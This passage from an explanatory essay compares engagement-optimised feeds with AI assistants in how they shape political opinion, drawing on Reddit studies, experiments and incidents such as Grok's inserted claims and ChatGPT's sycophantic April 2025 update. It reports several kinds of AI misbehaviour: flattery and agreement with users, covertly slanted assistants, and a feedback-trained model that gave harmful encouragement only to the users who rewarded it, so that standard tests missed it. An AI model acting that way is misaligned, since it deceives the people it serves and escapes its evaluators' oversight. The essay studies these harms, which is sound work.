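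Even a real fall in diversity could have a cause other than a feedback loop. A new version could narrow people's messages because it writes differently, even if it learned nothing from earlier users. The researchers could not see what data OpenAI used for each update, so they could not separate these explanations. They also measured which concepts people mentioned, rather than their opinions. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate may mention the same concepts, and a population could discuss fewer moral topics while disagreeing about them as much as before.

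### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

If AI-written comments influence readers and then enter training data, public forums are part of the loop too. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, concluded that ChatGPT had polarised r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), based on phrases that Democrats and Republicans use in Congress, and compared the change around ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the change around the same date a year earlier.

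According to their estimates, liberal authors became more liberal and conservative authors more conservative. But the published coefficients add up to almost no change when ChatGPT came out.

| Authors | Change in the comparison year (2021) | Change when ChatGPT came out (2022) | Published effect (the difference) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All liberal | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| All conservative | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
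| Less active liberal | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
| Less active conservative | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |

Nearly all of the published effect comes from the comparison year, when both groups moved towards the middle. Regression to the mean would produce that pattern. The researchers classed people as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to the start of December 2021, which includes the three months before the comparison date. Someone with neutral views who happened to use a few Republican phrases that autumn would count as conservative, and their later comments would drift back towards neutral. This drift was over by autumn 2022, so nothing similar appeared around ChatGPT's release.

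This explanation also accounts for the larger effect among less active authors, because a score based on only a few comments is more likely to be extreme by chance. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the larger effect to heavier use of ChatGPT. They could separate the two explanations by classifying authors using comments from before both comparison periods.

The study also found that comments that a detector flagged as AI-written tended to match the slant of whatever they replied to, even when the commenter usually leaned the other way. This fits other studies' findings on sycophancy in assistants, but detectors make mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not observe who had used ChatGPT. Hostility also fell slightly after ChatGPT's release, but the months before it included the 2022 midterm campaign, so the end of the election may explain the drop.

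In November 2026, Fengming Liu withdrew a second Reddit finding, reported that August, that conservatives had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release while progressives had not. Liu made the correction in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026), after redoing the analysis on all 6,056,593 comments from two political forums. The original measure of similarity gave higher scores to longer comments. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from about 109 words to 61 between 2019 and 2022 and then stopped shrinking, which looked like a sudden change in how alike they were.

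When Liu compared only comments of similar length, the shift among conservatives was 0.13 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.48. Liu also repeated the analysis for more than 2,000 other dates. The gap between conservatives and progressives changed more at ChatGPT's release than at 60% of those dates, so the release date does not stand out. Before-and-after studies of other AI releases need the same comparison with other dates, including the study based on three WildChat updates.

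In the reanalysis, people who first commented after ChatGPT's release wrote 73% of later comments on r/AskConservatives. Their comments resembled one another slightly more than those of established members did, but individual commenters' writing did not become more typical of their group. Left-wing and right-wing comments became more alike, but nearly all of that change happened between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Liu's data are still compatible with a small effect, and homogenisation might occur elsewhere.

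AI text is less varied than human text, but reading it does not necessarily make human discussion less varied. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found that the average similarity between pairs of comments in online discussions was 0.225 for human comments, 0.541 for ordinary AI comments and 0.458 for AI comments written in the style of particular people. Yet when AI agents joined discussions between people, the human discussion became broader, perhaps because the agents replied more often and asked questions.

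It is also unclear how quickly AI text is entering the forums that companies might use for training. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined 223,775 comments and found that machine-written ones had not increased faster in information-seeking communities than in others. This comparison would miss an increase that affected all communities equally, and the detector could reliably recognise only one model's comments.

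An AI company could test the whole loop much more directly by training two versions of an assistant that differ only in whether they learned from recent users, randomly assigning people to one or the other, and surveying their opinions for a year. If the loop matters, people using the version trained on recent users should become more alike, or more confident in views that were already common. The company would have to repeat this over several rounds of training, because one round could show whether the loop exists but not whether its effects accumulate.

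## Where the comparison between recommenders and assistants holds and where it fails

An assistant has fewer chances than a feed to influence someone's politics, but one conversation can have more effect than one post. Personalised feeds could drive groups apart, whereas a single assistant that answers hundreds of millions of people is more likely to bring their opinions together, even on questions it gets wrong. These differences could shrink if companies train assistants to please each user or let them raise subjects unprompted, both of which companies have already tried.

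### Six differences and their likely effects

| Condition | Engagement-optimised feed | Assistant | Likely effect of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the company optimises | Mostly predicted engagement | Mostly ratings of answers | Less outrage, more agreement |
| How politics reaches people | The feed shows it unasked | The user usually raises it | Much less exposure |
| Where the content comes from | Other people's posts | The model writes it | More persuasion per exposure |
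| Other people's approval | Visible likes and replies | Usually none | Less social pressure |
| What persists | Followed accounts | Memory of the user | Less lasting pressure from outside |
| What users share | Little, as each has a separate feed | One model, with some adaptation | More convergence, more shared error |

X's ranking rewards posts that provoke angry replies, whereas training an assistant on people's ratings can reward it for agreeing with them but not for angering them. Sycophancy is therefore the closest equivalent in assistants to a feed's bias towards hostile posts.

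The clearest reason to expect less influence from assistants than from recommenders is that they expose people to less political content. Even an assistant with hidden instructions to promote one side of an issue found an opportunity to do so in only 3.4% of conversations. Velez and colleagues add that people who bring up politics with an assistant are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change. This may not apply to an obscure ballot measure, on which even engaged voters have few settled views.

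A feed can show only what someone has already posted, whereas an assistant can write an argument for any position and address the user's particular doubts. But a feed's ranking also influences what people post, and assistants may be starting to influence what people publish through generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web pages so that assistants will draw on them.

Someone who reads a post on X can also see how many people liked it. An assistant's answer is normally private and has no such count, although some users may treat it as neutral or expert. The experiments that switched whole feeds did not vary like counts separately, so they cannot show how much visible approval matters.

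On X, the accounts a user follows keep supplying new posts after the user turns the ranking off. An assistant's memory mostly contains what the user has already said or asked, so it is more likely to reinforce the user's existing views than to push them in a new direction. If an operator removed a slant from an assistant, the slant's influence should therefore fade faster than the influence of X's ranking. In the pilot on Velez and colleagues' platform, little of the effect remained nine weeks after the slanted instructions ended, which fits this prediction.

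### The case for convergence

In early 2026, several writers argued that assistants could counteract the polarising influence of social media. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes diverging media, which give people more varied accounts of the world, from converging media, which give them similar ones. The printing press was a diverging medium because it helped Protestants spread their ideas and let scholars compare contradictory texts. American network television was a converging medium. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three network newscasts, which had much the same outlook.

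Matthews expects assistants to be a converging medium because companies train them on similar text and they give everyone much the same answers until a user supplies context. After a US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok answered that she had not, which annoyed many conservatives in the thread. Matthews writes that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

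The philosopher Dan Williams argues in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* that social media helped populists by exposing voters to opinions that elites had kept out of the press, while assistants favour expert opinion. The news site Hvylya quotes him calling assistants "a kind of anti-social media". He compares them to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago, in which experts would assemble facts and explain them to the public.

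There is also a commercial argument. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, writes that AI companies build mainly for lawyers, bankers and other professionals, who need accurate answers. His conclusion is about people who use a chatbot instead of a feed, but someone who uses one instead of reading a good newspaper might not become better informed.

The best evidence for convergence is Burn-Murdoch's finding that chatbots steer hardliners on both sides towards the centre. Burn-Murdoch also found that chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy claims about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism. People who post on social media endorse these claims more often than the general population does.

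The entrepreneur James Rosen-Birch criticises Burn-Murdoch's method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, then calculated each user's final opinion as 80% of their original view plus 20% of the chatbot's. Rosen-Birch points out that the persuasion study cited for this weighting tested chatbots instructed to persuade, and that simulated users may not respond as people do.

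This is a strong objection to any estimate of how far opinions move, but a weaker one to the finding about direction. A user at 0.8 who reads an answer at 0.3 moves to 0.7 if the answer has a weight of 20%, and to 0.795 if the weight is 1%. But averaging can only move a user towards the answer, so the method could not have detected people becoming more extreme because an assistant validated them. Rosen-Birch also says the analysis ignored sycophancy, whereas Burn-Murdoch writes that the result holds after accounting for it.

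### Pandering, partisan chatbots and shared error

Matthews's main doubt about his theory is sycophancy. He suspects that the worst cases involve a minority of users who have given the assistant a lot of context, but says he isn't sure. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues had already found in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (2024) that all five chatbots they tested tended to agree with users' opinions, though to different degrees.

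Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project. AI conversations were nearly three times less likely than social media to make people doubt their beliefs. This fits the theory that assistants pander to users, but social media also exposes people to hostile opponents, which may also explain the difference. People can also have fewer doubts without holding more extreme opinions. Most respondents (77%) wanted AI to offer more alternative viewpoints and corrections.

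Convergence also requires people to use assistants that give similar answers. Brookings, a US think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots. It found that only Grok had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted, but that newer chatbots on conservative social media sites were dividing the field politically. If partisans chose assistants as they choose news channels, each side could converge on a different account.

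Even where opinions converge, they may converge on a mistake. Suppose every source is wrong on 20% of questions. If the public is split equally among five independent sources, the chance that all five are wrong on the same question is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If everyone uses one source, the chance that everyone gets a wrong answer is 20%. The average person is misinformed equally often in both cases, but with five sources people are much more likely to meet someone with the right answer.

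Real assistants differ from one another but are not independent. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reports an analysis of 27 systems in which even the most diverse offered a range of claims nearly 19% narrower than a simple web search. But the range had widened over the previous three years.

Matthews acknowledges that television's shared account of the world was limited and slanted. In 1961, CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the South. Smith could say the same things a few years later because the country and the news organisations had changed. An assistant that reliably repeated expert opinion could similarly slow the correction of experts' mistakes.

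### Grok and the power of the operator

Because an assistant's users share a model, its operator can change everyone's answers from a single place. When Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations in May 2025, its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Nobody had to retrain the model or, as with a recommender, find existing posts that made the claim.

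A Tech Policy Press article presents Grok's behaviour as a sign that companies could use their models for political ends. It compares this power to the licensing of printing in England, which gave a London guild a near-monopoly for almost two centuries. Others might use assistants this way too, since the article mentions well-funded Russian operations to influence the output of Western models.

Users quickly noticed Grok's off-topic claims, but detecting a subtler slant takes regular testing. From July to November 2024, MIT researchers asked a dozen leading models 12,000 election questions almost daily, according to Fortune (2025). They collected more than 16 million answers. With a record like this, auditors can see when one company's answers suddenly change and its competitors' don't.

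The same test is harder to run on a feed, because the available posts change by the hour and every user sees a different selection. Outsiders can therefore check an assistant for a general slant more easily than they can check a feed, even though an assistant's operator has more direct control over content than a feed's operator does. They would have more trouble finding a slant that appeared only for certain users, such as those whose stored memories suggested they were undecided voters.

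### Training on users' reactions

The clearest case of an assistant becoming more like a feed was an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Along with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger.

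Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the model did well in standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it on 24 and 25 April. The company changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

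As Krueger and colleagues showed for recommenders, selecting versions by how users respond can favour a harmful trait. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said behavioural problems can block a launch. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up data, which it said are often useful. The update does not seem to have been the start of a general rise in sycophancy, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend across models.

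In experiments for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When users asked political questions, the model inferred their opinions and learned to agree strongly with even extreme ones.

In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to give harmful encouragement to users who rewarded it, even when they made up only 2% of users. It recognised them from cues about their character and behaved normally with everyone else. Because the model misbehaved only with particular users, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase in either.

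In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the model cannot tell which users want validation. They trained a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum's members had already judged each post.

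For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the model endorsed at-fault posters 3 to 4 points more often. It became more likely to endorse all posters, though it still distinguished at-fault posters from blameless ones as well as before. Endorsement rose almost as much among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as among those who did not ask (13 points).

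When users' goals were stated during training, the model instead learned to endorse people seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other posters who were at fault.

These results suggest that in politics, the effect of training an assistant on user approval depends on what it knows about each user. Without this knowledge, it might become somewhat more agreeable to everybody, which would weaken convergence across the population. If it has this knowledge, it might still moderate most people's opinions while encouraging a minority who reward agreement. However, both experiments used small models and simulated users, and Zhang and colleagues did not test political questions.

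### Advertising

Social media companies earn more when people spend more time on their feeds, because they can show more advertisements. OpenAI now has part of the same incentive with ChatGPT. It introduced advertising there in February 2026, and the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

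By the end of August, OpenAI was earning advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). That is less than a dollar a year for each of its more than one billion weekly users. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions, business customers and developers, who may care more about accuracy than pleasant conversation.

OpenAI says that advertisements stay separate from ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see users' chats. At the launch in India, only adults on the Free and Go plans were to see ads, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* (2026). If ads do stay separate from answers, advertisers cannot buy a slanted answer. But OpenAI would still gain from longer or more frequent conversations, so it might favour chatbot behaviour that brings people back.

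It is unclear whether sycophancy brings people back. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce it because it increases engagement. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use assistants for emotional support, participants who recognised overt flattery were still drawn to it. But *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who noticed sycophancy stopped conversing with the assistant and used it only for practical tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot, so companies may gain little from making assistants noticeably more agreeable.

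### Digests and memory

An assistant that prepares a digest without being asked is much more like a feed, because users no longer have to request the content. OpenAI introduced such a digest, ChatGPT Pulse, for some subscribers in September 2025. On Velez and colleagues' platform, a digest story and suggested topics nearly doubled the share of the covert group who had encountered the target issue. But the two features started only a week apart and all participants received both, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

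A digest of stories chosen by predicted clicks would itself be a recommender, combined with an assistant that could discuss each story. Earlier findings about feeds would then apply to the choice of stories, and findings about persuasion would apply to the conversations about them.

Memory could make both more personal. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy, but had no evidence of a broad increase. Jain and colleagues later found such an effect in some models but not in others. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of a further danger, "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' wishes in its owner's favour while appearing to serve them. The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure it in any current product.

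### From eight weeks to several years

How much Velez and colleagues' covert effect would shift opinion over several years depends mainly on how much of it lasts. The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that every eight weeks, or about 6.5 times a year, a slanted assistant adds the 0.034 SD they measured.

| Assumption about fading | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
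| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing fades | 0.22 SD | 1.1 SD | 2.2 SD |
| 40% survives each month | 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD |
| 14% is permanent and the rest fades quickly | 0.06 SD | 0.19 SD | 0.34 SD |

If 40% survives each month, about 16% survives from one eight-week period to the next, and the total levels off at

$$\frac{0.034}{1 - 0.4^2} \approx 0.04$$

The 40% figure is roughly the share of the effect that remained a month after the persuasive conversations in the 2025 British experiments. The effect faded at a similar rate in the pilot on Velez and colleagues' platform. About 60% remained after three weeks, which corresponds to just under half after a month.

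Effects on opinion are very unlikely to accumulate at a steady rate. X's algorithm produced a shift of 0.12 SD in seven weeks, which at that rate would reach about 0.9 SD in a year, yet long-standing users of the ranked feed gave much the same answers as newcomers to it.

It is harder to rule out that a small part of the shift is permanent. In the longest follow-up of persuasive conversations, 14% of the shift remained after five to ten months. If that part never faded, it would add little to the total effect in the first year but make up most of it after ten years. To detect it, a one-year experiment would have to distinguish 0.04 SD from 0.06 SD, a difference smaller than the margin of error in Velez and colleagues' estimate (about 0.035 SD).

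All the effects in the table could also be close to zero or about twice as large, because the confidence interval for the eight-week effect runs from 0 to 0.07 SD. The calculations assume that the hundredth argument works as well as the first and that nobody exposes the slant for ten years. They model an operator that deliberately promotes one position, so they are not an estimate of drift from ordinary assistants.

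### What outside researchers can see

Researchers can observe feeds through dummy accounts, browser extensions and data that users donate, and they can read the ranking code that X publishes. Where a platform offers a chronological feed, they can pay users to switch to it and survey them afterwards. But browser extensions have mostly missed phone use, and the published code does not include the data X used to train its models. Meta's academic partners could change feeds within the apps and compare them with survey answers only because the company cooperated. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms.

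Assistants are easier to test than feeds, but their use is harder to observe. Anyone can send a model the same prompt thousands of times, although the answers may differ from those in the consumer app, where the company adds a system prompt and perhaps memory. Real conversations are private, so researchers rely on collections that volunteers agreed to release, such as WildChat, and summaries that companies choose to publish, such as Anthropic's figures on elections. Neither source shows whether a user's opinions changed afterwards. Outsiders also cannot see which conversations a company used for training, so Qiu and colleagues could not test directly for a feedback loop.

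Velez and colleagues built their own assistant, which let them combine conversation logs, random assignment and repeated surveys, but only for about 3,000 paid participants. An AI company could offer outside researchers the same combination for far more users. With users' consent, it could randomly turn memory or a news digest on or off and let the researchers survey those users for several years.
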